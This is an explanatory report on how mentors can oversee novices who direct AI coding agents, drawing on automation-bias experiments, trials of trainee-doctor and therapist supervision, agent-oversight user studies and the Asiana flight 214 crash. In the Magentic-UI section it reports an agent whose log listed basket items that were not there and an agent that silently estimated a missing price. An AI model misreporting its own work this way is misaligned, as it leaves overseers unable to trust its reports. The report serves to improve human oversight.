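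That result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the comparison group received error-free advice and no group worked without AI. Some of the 14-point difference may come from correct advice helping the comparison group, rather than from errors misleading the first group. This matters for mentors because the question is whether seeing the agent's wrong answer makes them perform worse than seeing no answer.

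The most encouraging result comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which did compare people's answers with their own unaided ones. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI suggestions barely changed their accuracy, but their unaided first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had very few correct answers to lose. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, which is a better sign that experience helps.

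Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. People tended to defer more when they saw it first, even the physicians. When the suggestion also came with an explanation in words, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy, after everyone had answered twice.

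This is the finding that applies most directly to mentors. A mentor who reviews finished work nearly always sees the agent's answer first, often with an explanation, so an ordinary review lacks the conditions in which experts best resist wrong AI output. A mentor could recreate those conditions by reading the task and noting what a correct solution must handle before opening the agent's work, but this takes time.

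None of these figures is a general rate at which AI misleads experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases in computational pathology, while physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The second figure covers only cases where the physician was right, the AI was wrong and a citation seemed to support the AI's answer. The effect of time pressure is also unclear. In the pathology experiment, it did not make automation bias more frequent, but it may have made the errors more severe.

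### Experts as overseers

In all these experiments, the expert answered a question with AI advice available. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, tested something closer to a mentor's sign-off. Its system, g-AMIE, interviewed patients by text without giving them individual medical advice, then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. An experienced physician read the draft alongside the full transcript, edited it, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

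The researchers ran 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Two groups of less senior clinicians, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, also did the AI's job in the same scenarios under the same rules. The 20 overseeing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each draft.

Their edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases, 16.7% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, and 6.7% of the AI's cases. The edits made the diagnosis worse in 21.7% of the AI's cases.

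Most of the AI's diagnoses had no error to find, so the 93.3% figure doesn't show the share of the AI's errors that the overseers missed. By an automated rating, the AI's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of its cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other group. But independent physicians judged that in most cases the overseers had not edited the notes appropriately. The overseers didn't know which drafts came from the AI, so they can't have deferred to it because it was an AI, though they may have deferred to a draft that read well.

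The study does not show how well a mentor would oversee a novice who runs an agent, because the less senior clinicians worked without AI. Vedadi and colleagues also think it probably underestimates clinicians, because the format was unfamiliar to them. Still, the study suggests that as agents improve and most of the work is already right, mentors will have fewer errors to fix, and a larger share of their changes will be to work that was correct.

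Direct evidence on experts and agents working side by side is harder to interpret. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents at an X-ray facility. For one group of agents, the person detected 12% of the errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The analysis traced only errors that somebody on the team had corrected, so these percentages are not the catch rates used in the two-checker formula. Counting errors that nobody noticed would lower them. The person also had less need to catch an error that another agent was about to catch.

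An expert can avoid most shared blind spots by redoing the task from scratch and comparing the answers. Experts seem inclined to do this without being asked. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with twelve people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology, some of them still undergraduates. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's mark, even though they had been told to oversee the system.

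That left them less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants in all four groups concluded that they could not finish this way, and many found it frustrating. They then proposed checking only some of the answers, such as those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, or those where a few points decided whether a student passed. Some also talked about choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Faas and colleagues did not report how many of the AI's errors participants caught, so it is unclear which of these choices would have worked. A mentor with a queue of agent-made changes also has to choose which ones to check, usually without knowing where the agent is weak.

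## Does closer supervision of trainee doctors and therapists protect patients?

A mentor who can't check everything has to decide how closely to watch each novice. Hospitals face the same decision with residents, who are qualified doctors treating patients while they train in a specialty. Researchers have tested closer supervision of residents in randomised trials. These trials didn't involve AI, so they apply to novices operating AI agents only by analogy.

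In two of these trials, supervising residents more closely did not clearly benefit patients. But the residents with less supervision could still reach a senior doctor, so neither trial shows that trainees can safely work alone.

### In the room or within reach

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, report a nine-month trial in the general medical service of a large teaching hospital. Twenty-two attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, each provided both closer and standard supervision, in random order. Under closer supervision, they joined the residents' work rounds, where the team goes through its patients. Under standard supervision, they stayed away from these rounds but remained available. Standard supervision was still fairly close, since the attendings directly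 supervised the care of new admissions and met the residents later in the day to discuss existing patients.

The trial covered 1,259 patients over 5,772 patient-days. There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 with standard supervision (P = .21). If closer supervision made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

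The error rate was about 15% lower with closer supervision, which would be well worth having, but the trial was too small to show whether the difference was real. Treating the two groups' confidence intervals as independent gives a rough range from 35% fewer errors to 11% more. By the same rough calculation, a trial would need about five times as many patient-days to detect a 15% reduction reliably. Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor who summarised the trial for colleagues, concluded that having the attending on work rounds does not improve patient safety, which is too strong a claim for this evidence. Ciarkowski also points out that the trial took place in a single hospital whose training programme emphasises residents' autonomy, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

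The effects on the trainees were clearer. The team spent the same time discussing existing patients under both arrangements, but interns (first-year residents) spoke for 55 minutes when the attending was there, compared with 64 when the attending was not. With the attending present, 72% of interns reported feeling autonomous, compared with 91% without. Among the more senior residents, the figures were 58% and 97%. If a mentor who sits in on a novice's session with an agent has the same effect, the mentor will hear less of what the novice does and doesn't understand.

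The attendings, however, rated the quality of care higher when they joined the rounds. They may have been right, since the trial can't exclude a real improvement, but they were judging care they had helped to give. An organisation that asks its mentors whether close oversight is working will have the same problem.

A trial in intensive care provides firmer evidence on having a senior doctor present at night. In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) studied a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital for a year. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist (a senior doctor who specialises in intensive care) stayed in the unit with the residents from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the residents could telephone the daytime intensivists and fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training).

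Among 1,598 patients, having an intensivist present on the first night had no detectable effect on length of stay or deaths in the unit. There, 19% of patients died when an intensivist was present that night and 18% when one was not. The confidence interval runs from 10% fewer deaths to 28% more, which makes a large benefit unlikely. Kerlin and colleagues also found no significant benefit for the sickest patients, for those admitted at night, or during the weeks when the residents were least experienced. The last comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because it covers only about ten weeks.

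The residents in this trial had senior support even on nights without an intensivist in the unit. The unit expected them to review every new admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour, in person or by telephone. On a typical night without an intensivist there, the intensivists at home received two calls and the fellows another two. Kerlin and colleagues suggest that well-trained residents with this kind of access may do as well as residents with an intensivist at the bedside, and that a unit with strong daytime staffing may have little room to improve.

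An earlier observational study they cite fits this explanation. Having an intensivist at night was associated with lower mortality in 22 American units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients during the day, but not in 27 units where their daytime involvement was compulsory. Extra supervision seems to help most where there was little before.

The one-hour rule would be the easiest part of this trial for a mentor to copy. Residents had to call about specified events and discuss their decisions, even when they felt sure of them. With a similar rule, a mentor would depend less on novices' doubts, which are a poor guide to silent defects.

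### When trainees work alone

Evidence about trainees with little or no supervision comes mostly from observational studies, because hospitals can't easily assign patients to doctors who have nobody to ask for help. These studies are hard to interpret, mainly because senior doctors supervise more closely when they expect problems. Good supervision can then look harmful because the patients treated under it were sicker to begin with.

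Chen, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, analysed 258,738 visits to three hospitals in Taiwan between 2015 and 2019. They measured the time from a resident's first order to the attending's first recorded change or note. They compared outcomes for patients whose attending stepped in later with outcomes for those whose attending stepped in within half an hour, adjusting for age, vital signs, existing illnesses and other differences. The figures for return visits cover patients the hospital had sent home.

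| Time the resident worked alone | Returned within 72 hours | Adjusted odds of returning | Adjusted odds of death within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 3.2% | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 3.2% | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 120 to 210 minutes | 3.7% | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Over 210 minutes | 4.3% | 1.26 | 0.32 |

In the last column, patients were much less likely to die when the senior doctor stayed away for hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that residents called for help early when a patient's condition worried them, which is more plausible than the senior doctor's absence protecting patients. The adjustments evidently did not remove this difference in patients' condition between the groups.

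The rise in return visits after two hours is therefore hard to interpret too. An attending can step in after more than three and a half hours only if the patient is still in the department, and patients who stay that long may have more complicated problems. The median stay was 320 minutes for patients whose attending stepped in that late, compared with 93 minutes for those whose attending stepped in within half an hour. Late supervision may have caused some of the extra return visits, but the study can't separate its effect from that of difficult cases or a busy shift.

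Chen and colleagues conclude that 30 to 120 minutes may be an appropriate period for residents to work independently. Their data support the narrower claim that, in this range, there was no significant increase in return visits among patients well enough to go home. The study excluded patients assigned to the critical-care area, so it provides no evidence about leaving residents alone with them.

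Reviews mostly find that supervised trainees do about as well as senior doctors. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues, 2012) found 43 studies that compared the two, nearly all of them in surgery. Patient outcomes did not differ significantly in 31 of the studies, though in 12 of those 31 the trainees took significantly longer to operate.

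Some of the exceptions involved residents working without a senior doctor. In a study of emergency Caesarean sections in Calabar, Nigeria, patients of unsupervised residents had more complications and stayed in hospital longer. In another study, radiology residents' preliminary readings had a discrepancy rate of 13.6%. van der Leeuw and colleagues conclude that adequate supervision and extra operating time could benefit patients. However, most of the studies were observational, and surgeons may give trainees easier operations, which would make supervised trainees look better than they are.

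Supervision doesn't always show a benefit, even compared with no supervision. The review *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* describes a study of outpatients with heart, stomach, lung and kidney problems, among others. Those whose doctors had direct supervision did not have significantly better health outcomes than those whose doctors had none. Many outpatient decisions may be routine enough, or easy enough to correct at the next visit, that a second doctor rarely changes the result, but the study can't show whether that is the reason.

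An earlier review by Farnan and colleagues was more favourable, concluding that closer supervision of medical trainees was associated with better patient and educational outcomes. But an appraisal of that review, *A systematic review* (2013), warned that the review might have missed relevant studies and that those it included were of limited quality. Hospital-level comparisons provide even weaker evidence. *Is the presence of medical trainees associated with increased mortality* found that hospitals with many trainees had the highest mortality burden after weekend admissions. It suggests examining weekend supervision but can't show that supervision caused the difference.

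### Which trainees need it most

New trainees should benefit most from supervision, and the start of the training year offers a natural test because many inexperienced residents arrive at once. van der Leeuw and colleagues found 19 studies of this period. Fourteen found no difference in patient outcomes. Of the other five, one found higher mortality that fell over the year, and another found a spike in fatal medication errors.

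The 14 studies do not show that inexperience is harmless, because closer supervision may prevent the extra errors that beginners would otherwise make. In the Taiwanese hospitals, attendings were more likely to step in within half an hour in August, when the new trainees started, than in January (odds ratio 1.51). An organisation that sees no extra incidents when novices start using agents could wrongly conclude that they need less oversight and cut the supervision that prevented those incidents.

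Experience also seemed to lengthen the time a resident could safely work alone. In the Taiwanese data, the period without an increase in return visits grew longer from the most junior trainees to second-year residents, though with the same problem that sicker patients got help earlier. Van der Leeuw and colleagues found ten studies comparing residents at different stages, and six reported better outcomes or more satisfied patients with more senior residents. One study of surgery in American veterans' hospitals found that different levels of supervision did not increase deaths or complications, perhaps because surgeons there were already matching supervision to the resident and the operation.

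The case for direct supervision is therefore strongest for trainees who are new to a task, and for procedures where a mistake does harm before anyone can correct it. It is weaker for routine decisions by trainees who already know the work and must call a supervisor about specified events. This is a judgement from uneven evidence, since no trial in these reviews compared all these combinations.

### What supervisors do for therapy clients

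Psychotherapy supervision is more like a mentor reviewing work afterwards. The supervisor usually isn't in the room and often relies on the therapist's account of the session, and so can miss whatever the therapist leaves out.

*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) combined results from controlled trials. Across seven trials, supervision reduced patients' symptoms by 0.24 standard deviations (confidence interval 0 to 0.48), a small effect just short of statistical significance.

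The effects on the therapists were larger when supervision was compared with no supervision. Their competence was 0.95 standard deviations higher, and their working relationship with patients was 1.12 standard deviations better. When supervision was compared with another form of supervision, the differences were only 0.12 and 0.05. As in the hospital evidence, having some supervision seemed to matter more than having a particular kind. But each figure comes from only three or four comparisons, and Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

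Results vary a lot between trials. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* reports that in a 2006 trial by Bambling and colleagues, supervision reduced clients' depression by 0.50 or 0.76 standard deviations compared with no supervision, depending on its focus. In another trial, supervision that included listening to recordings of sessions had almost no effect on symptoms. The researchers suggested that listening left less time to discuss the cases. Mentors who read through an agent's long record during a short meeting could have the same problem.

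A third trial randomly chose which patients a therapist discussed in supervision, rather than which therapists received it. Supervision showed no benefit, possibly because the therapists applied what they had learned to their other patients too. An organisation would have the same problem if it compared a novice's reviewed changes with the same novice's unreviewed ones, because better teaching by the mentor would also improve the unreviewed changes and make the difference look smaller.

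Researchers have also studied whether it matters who the supervisor is. Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) found that supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in clients' outcomes. Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues (2020), in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, repeated the analysis with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors at a university counselling centre and again found less than 1%. Rousmaniere also worked on the second study, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

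The figure of less than 1% measures how much supervisors differ from one another in their effect on clients' outcomes, not the overall effect of supervision. If every supervisor improved every client's outcome by the same amount, supervisors would account for none of the variation, however large the improvement. The studies can't show what would have happened without supervision.

The figure is also not as small as it sounds. If supervisors accounted for 1% of the variation, a supervisor one standard deviation better than average would improve a client's outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation. Therapists themselves account for only a modest share. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) puts it at 5.1% in a sample of 69 therapists and 4,580 clients, and Wampold (2005) cites a reanalysis of a large depression trial that put it at about 8%. A supervisor influences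 the client only through the therapist, so the supervisor's share is likely to be smaller.

Some psychotherapy researchers nevertheless see the result as a reason to change supervision. In the interview *Daryl Chow on Reigniting Clinical Supervision*, Chow calls it concerning, given how much time, effort and money goes into supervision, though he doesn't call it a crisis. Scott Miller, who writes about using client feedback to guide treatment, argues that supervision gives therapists important emotional support but that they need something else to become more effective. He cites a 2015 study by Goldberg and colleagues in which therapists improved over time while doing several things, including routinely measuring clients' progress.

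That suggestion is useful for mentors regardless of how the 1% should be interpreted. A therapy supervisor who never learns how clients fared can't tell which advice worked. Similarly, a mentor who approves an agent's changes but never hears about defects found later has little chance to improve.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

The most obvious difference is speed. An agent can do far more in two hours than a resident working alone, and a novice may be running several agents. The Taiwanese study's two-hour limit would therefore be a poor guide to how often a mentor should check the work. A limit on the amount of work, or on the number of risky actions, would suit agents better than a time limit. None of these trials tested how many trainees one senior can supervise, although research on anaesthesia staffing is relevant to that question.

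A resident can also usually explain their own decisions, such as why they put a patient on a certain drug. If the explanation is poor, the attending knows where to look next. A novice who directed an agent may have to ask the agent why it chose a particular design. Questioning the novice is still worthwhile, but it mainly shows what the novice understands, so the mentor has to examine the work separately.

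A resident has finished medical school, while a novice may have no training in the domain. Telephone supervision worked well enough in Pennsylvania with residents who could recognise a critical event and describe it accurately. A novice may not recognise the equivalent event in software, such as an agent changing who can read a customer's records, so the system would have to detect such events and alert the mentor.

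Intensive care also makes many problems visible. The Pennsylvania unit normally had one nurse for every two patients, and both nurses and residents could telephone the intensivists, so several people might raise the alarm if a patient deteriorated. Nobody gets such a warning about a silent defect in an agent's work, so the trials' results on senior doctors supervising from a distance probably apply better to an agent's visible failures.

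Mentors have an easier job than senior doctors in one respect, because most software changes can wait until the mentor is back at work. A patient who arrives in intensive care at three in the morning needs treatment then, so the hospital must either keep an expert there all night or let the resident act. Requiring sign-off before an agent's riskier changes take effect may therefore cause only a delay, whereas a hospital would have to pay for another night shift.

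## What must a mentor see, and when must they step in?

Before signing off, a mentor can look at the finished work, read the record of the novice's prompts and the agent's actions, or sit with the novice while the agent runs. Each option takes longer than the one before and shows the mentor more about how the novice works, but the extra time doesn't always help the mentor find errors.

### What the record adds to the finished work

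Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, gave experienced engineers both the finished work and the record. First, ten junior engineers with at most a year of full-time experience had 30 minutes to debug a web application using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The application had three bugs and froze without displaying an error. Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none.

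Five senior engineers, with 8 to 26 years' experience, then each reviewed two juniors. They had 12 minutes per junior to look at the code, the junior's written account of the problem, the exchange with the agent, and statistics such as which suggestions the junior had accepted.

Some of the problems the seniors spotted were in the code itself. One senior found edits unrelated to the bugs and wanted the junior to read the agent's changes more carefully. Two wanted to see tests alongside the fixes.

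Other problems showed up only in the record. One junior kept prompting without reading what the agent proposed, and the problem remained after the fifth try. The senior called this a "prompting spiral". Another junior fixed all three bugs, but the senior who read the exchange thought one of the agent's answers made little sense and the fix was poor practice. Three of the five seniors wanted juniors to use ordinary tools such as debuggers and logs as well as the agent.

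The seniors also used the prompts to judge the juniors themselves. One took a question about what a function did as a sign that the junior felt overwhelmed. Another guessed how well a junior knew React, the application's framework, from the wording of the prompts. Feng and colleagues did not check whether these guesses were right.

The researchers had shown the seniors all three bugs before the reviews began, so the study gives no catch rate and doesn't show whether reading the record helps a mentor find an error they don't already know about. It does suggest that in 12 minutes an experienced reader can find something useful to say about how a novice works, which is encouraging for teaching.

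The finished work alone can be misleading. One junior, who was unfamiliar with the programming language, fixed no bugs and mostly asked the agent to explain concepts. Another fixed two bugs in seven minutes and said afterwards that Cursor had done the work. A mentor who saw only the results would probably have worried about the first junior and praised the second.

The prompt history also leaves things out. One senior wanted more detailed timings, because accepting changes one after another is very different from reading each one first. One junior told the researchers about normally going on Instagram while the agent works, which no prompt history would show.

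### Should mentors read the prompts?

The seniors disagreed about reviewing developers' prompts. One thought that prompts reveal how a developer reasons, and another thought that reviewing them would help people share good ones. A third compared the practice to questioning someone about their use of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

Feng and colleagues propose a compromise they call "prompt and code reviews". Along with the code, the junior would submit a description of the problem and the expected result, the key prompts, and a short explanation, in their own words, of why they chose this approach. They would pick two or three prompts rather than submit the whole history, because code review already takes a lot of time and juniors may not want a senior to see all their false starts.

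The written explanation is probably the most useful part, because a mentor can compare what the novice expected with what the agent did. Letting the novice choose the prompts is riskier, because novices can't pick out the prompt that led to an error they haven't noticed, and they may leave out their most embarrassing exchange. A mentor could reduce this problem by also choosing a stretch of the record at random. Nobody has tested either version, and Feng and colleagues call for research on the best format and on how much work it would add.

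### A reasonable process can lead to a wrong answer

The three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* suggest that finding more errors by reading an agent's own record of its actions is harder than a mentor might expect. Each study had twelve participants and used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran the agent and could correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

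Sometimes the record was false. In a pizza-ordering task, the agent's log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. In a recipe search, the agent usually went wrong because it didn't scroll down to a relevant section of the page. That kind of error is hard to spot in a list of actions because the problem is an action the agent never took.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except that process.

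The third study tested the redesigned screen, which included this checklist. Accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct compared with 35 of 48 on the old screen. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the old screen. The researchers suspect that green ticks contributed to this, because the screen showed one whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, whether or not it had.

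These participants were not experts checking work in their own field, and an expert might know at once that guessing a price was a bad idea. A mentor would still do well to write the list of requirements themselves and to tick an item only after checking the result or its source. The agent's list of assumptions is worth reading first, because it can reveal decisions that nobody asked the novice about.

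### Working alongside the novice

Two of the seniors Feng and colleagues interviewed would rather work alongside a junior than read the prompts afterwards. The closest established practice is pair programming, in which two people work together on the same code, usually at one computer.

Hannay, Dybå and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, combined the results of experiments comparing pairs with programmers working alone. Pairs produced slightly better work and finished sooner, but spent more working hours in total. The results varied a lot between studies, and there were signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published, so the true benefit may be smaller.

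A large trial of professionals by Arisholm and colleagues (2007) suggests that the extra time is worthwhile when juniors work on complex systems. Among 295 programmers, pairs were no more likely overall than individuals to produce a correct solution, and they used 84% more working time. On the more complex of two systems, however, the proportion of correct solutions was 48% higher for pairs, and most of that gain came from juniors. The juniors worked with other juniors, so the trial shows that a second person can help a beginner with difficult work, but it doesn't measure how much an expert would add.

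A novice paired with an expert may stop taking part. Plonka and colleagues (2012) analysed pair-programming sessions in four companies and found that some developers could no longer follow their partner's work or contribute to it. The causes included social pressure on inexperienced developers and time pressure. The interns in the trial by Finn and colleagues also spoke less when the senior doctor joined their rounds.

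An agent could make this worse, because a mentor who takes over the prompting can get a correct result in minutes while the novice watches. One senior in the study by Feng and colleagues teaches by asking juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to see next. The second question would work particularly well with an agent. If the novice has to predict, before the agent starts, what it will change, a wrong prediction exposes a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct.

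### Oversight before the agent starts

Much of a mentor's oversight can take place before there is any work to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 developers who regularly use agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, and describes four forms of oversight:

- Control set in advance: the developer limits what the agent may do, for example with a list of things it must never delete.
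- Co-planning: the developer and the agent settle on a plan, often dividing the task into small parts that the developer can test separately.
- Live monitoring: the developer watches the agent work and intervenes if necessary.
- Later review: the developer checks and corrects the result.

A mentor is well placed to help a novice with the first two. They can set the same limits for several novices at once, and a plan is usually much shorter than the work that follows from it. One developer learned not to leave an agent entirely to itself, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. A mentor will probably notice when a plan leaves such a decision open, even if the novice doesn't.

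Approving the plan doesn't replace checking the work, however. Several of the developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They were experienced and knew that agents make mistakes, but they used these shortcuts because a full review took too long. A busy mentor will face the same temptation.

The developers rarely monitored agents live. When they did, they mostly glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. The researchers think live monitoring was rare partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents now take on much longer jobs than they did when the interviews took place in July and August 2025, so skipping live monitoring is riskier.

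Correcting an agent in the middle of a run can also be hard. One developer found that giving the agent better information didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If that is typical, a mentor who steps in late wastes most of the run, so mentors have good reason to check the first part of a long task before the agent continues.

The interviews also show that an expert can easily become a novice. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line of the code and thought it "looked legit". A mentor who reviews work outside their own field may also be judging it mostly by whether it looks right.

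### Why novices don't ask for help

A mentor on call sees nothing until the novice asks, and novices have reasons to stay silent even when they know something is wrong. Kennedy and colleagues (2009) studied how medical trainees in Canadian hospitals decided whether to ask a senior doctor for support. The trainees considered the patient, but they also believed that asking too often would damage their credibility. Some waited for a good moment to ask, or worked out a plan first to look competent. Planning first probably helps trainees learn, but waiting for a good moment could harm a patient.

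Novices also withhold information after the event. Ladany and colleagues (1996) asked therapists in training what they had not told their supervisors. Nearly all had withheld something, and many had kept clinical mistakes to themselves. Supervisors usually evaluate trainees as well as help them, so admitting a mistake can count against the trainee. Mentors who give sign-off have the same two roles.

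AI tools give novices another way to avoid asking colleagues. One junior in the study by Feng and colleagues contacted teammates less often because they could ask an AI model instead. Another recalled a mentor hinting that the internet had all the answers, and took this to mean they were asking too many questions. A third junior's mentor told them to put any further questions to ChatGPT.

When novices take their questions to an AI model, the mentor saves time, and the model can answer many basic questions well. But the mentor no longer hears the questions that would have shown where the novice was struggling. Pride may also keep novices quiet, since it is hard to admit confusion to the person who decides whether the work is good enough. One junior said they would feel uneasy about submitting code they didn't understand: "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works".

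When juniors do ask for help, they may give the mentor too little information. One senior complained that juniors regularly reported that something didn't work without suggesting why. A mentor could ask novices to state briefly, with every request, what they expected, what happened instead, and what they think the cause is. This might discourage some novices from calling at all, so it would be safer to make certain calls compulsory, as the intensive care unit in the Pennsylvania trial did. If novices have to call about every change to customer data, calling reveals nothing about their competence.

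### Asiana flight 214

A mentor who is present the whole time can still step in too late. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. An instructor was supervising a captain who was new to the aircraft. In *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists the instructor's "inadequate supervision" as one of five contributing factors. The others include the crew's fatigue and the complexity of the aircraft's automation.

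The trainee was an experienced pilot with 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them were in the 777, according to Lacagnina (2014) in *Mismanaged Descent*. Outside a simulator, he had never flown a 777 on this kind of approach, descending by sight without the usual radio signal for the correct descent path. The instructor had over 3,200 hours in the 777 but had never supervised a trainee before. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) notes that his own training had not given him a chance to supervise one while an experienced instructor watched.

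The aircraft was too high as it neared the airport. The trainee chose an autopilot setting that he thought would bring it down faster, but the aircraft began to climb because he had already entered a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls engine power, into a mode that no longer maintained the aircraft's speed.

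The display showed the new mode, but neither the two pilots nor the first officer observing them noticed it. The trainee hadn't announced the setting he chose, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. The trainee believed the autothrottle would always keep them from flying too slowly. The aircraft was working as designed, but for the crew this was much like a silent defect.

Other instructors might not have understood the autothrottle either. Albright, a pilot who has published extracts from the NTSB report, includes interviews in which investigators asked four Asiana instructors how it would behave in a similar situation. Two knew, one was wrong and one said he didn't know. An experienced supervisor offers little protection against a misunderstanding they share with the trainee.

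The last 35 seconds show how the chance to intervene disappeared. The times come from the NTSB extracts.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 35 | At 500 feet, the aircraft was descending too fast with its engines idle. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing, but they continued. |
| 30 | The instructor said that the aircraft was on the correct path. |
| 18 | The aircraft reached 200 feet. The instructor noticed at about this height that it was too slow. |
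| 16 | The instructor said, "it's low". |
| 11 | A caution alert sounded. Tests suggest that abandoning the landing now would still have prevented the crash. |
| 7 | The instructor increased engine power. |
| 2 | The instructor called, "go around", the order to abandon the landing. |

The instructor increased power about 11 seconds after noticing the low speed, which was about four seconds too late. If he had taken as long to react after the aircraft passed 500 feet, he would have increased power 24 seconds before impact, with 13 seconds to spare. So the 500-foot threshold was early enough, but the crew either didn't notice that they had failed to meet it or thought the deviation was minor.

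Their decision to continue wasn't unusual. The NTSB report cites industry figures showing that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Most of those landings end safely, so pilots learn that they can ignore the rule.

The instructor spoke up several times, but his remarks were vague. When he said earlier that the aircraft seemed a little high, the trainee had to ask whether he meant too high. According to Lacagnina, the trainee apparently thought the instructor's "it's low" referred to the aircraft's height and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. Telling the trainee to go around would have left much less room for misunderstanding.

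It was also unclear who should act. An NTSB investigator explains in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) that each pilot believed the other was responsible for abandoning the landing, possibly because the airline's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority to do so. The instructor was in command, but the training had blurred the two pilots' roles. The instructor was doing some of the trainee's tasks, and the trainee was more deferential than usual.

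The trainee had his own reasons for not speaking up. He told investigators he was afraid of failing the training flight if the lights beside the runway showed he was far too low. He also found the approach "very stressful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. The magazine Wings reported that he hadn't worn sunglasses because it would have seemed impolite in front of his instructor. A trainee who worries that much about manners may find it very hard to overrule an instructor or admit to being lost.

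This single accident can't show how often late intervention causes harm, partly because investigators study crashes far more closely than flights on which an instructor stepped in late without harm. It is useful to mentors for its detailed timing, which records of ordinary supervision rarely include.

### What a step-in rule needs

A step-in rule tells a mentor and a novice when to stop the agent. It needs a threshold that they set beforehand, enough time to act, and someone with clear authority to stop the work. The airline Asiana had a threshold that left enough time, but its pilots were unsure who should act, and crews often ignored such thresholds.

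The threshold for stepping in should be an event that the mentor, the novice or the system can detect without judging whether the work is good. A novice can follow "Stop if the agent changes a file outside the plan", but "Call me if something looks wrong" requires judgement that a novice lacks. Setting the threshold beforehand also spares the mentor from deciding under pressure whether a small deviation matters.

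The time needed is the sum of three delays:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time until the harm is irreversible

On flight 214, the instructor's slowest step was noticing the problem. The aircraft descended through 500 feet about 35 seconds before impact, and the instructor recognised the low speed only about 17 seconds later. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so a mentor watching the screen would have no realistic chance of preventing it. The system has to block actions like that until the mentor approves them. Problems that develop more slowly leave the mentor time to intervene.

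| Event | Time before serious harm | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete live data or change who can read it | Seconds | The system blocks the action until the mentor approves it |
| The agent edits files outside the agreed plan | Minutes or hours | The system pauses the agent and alerts the mentor |
| The agent fails three times to fix the same fault | Usually hours or longer | The novice stops and shows the mentor the record |

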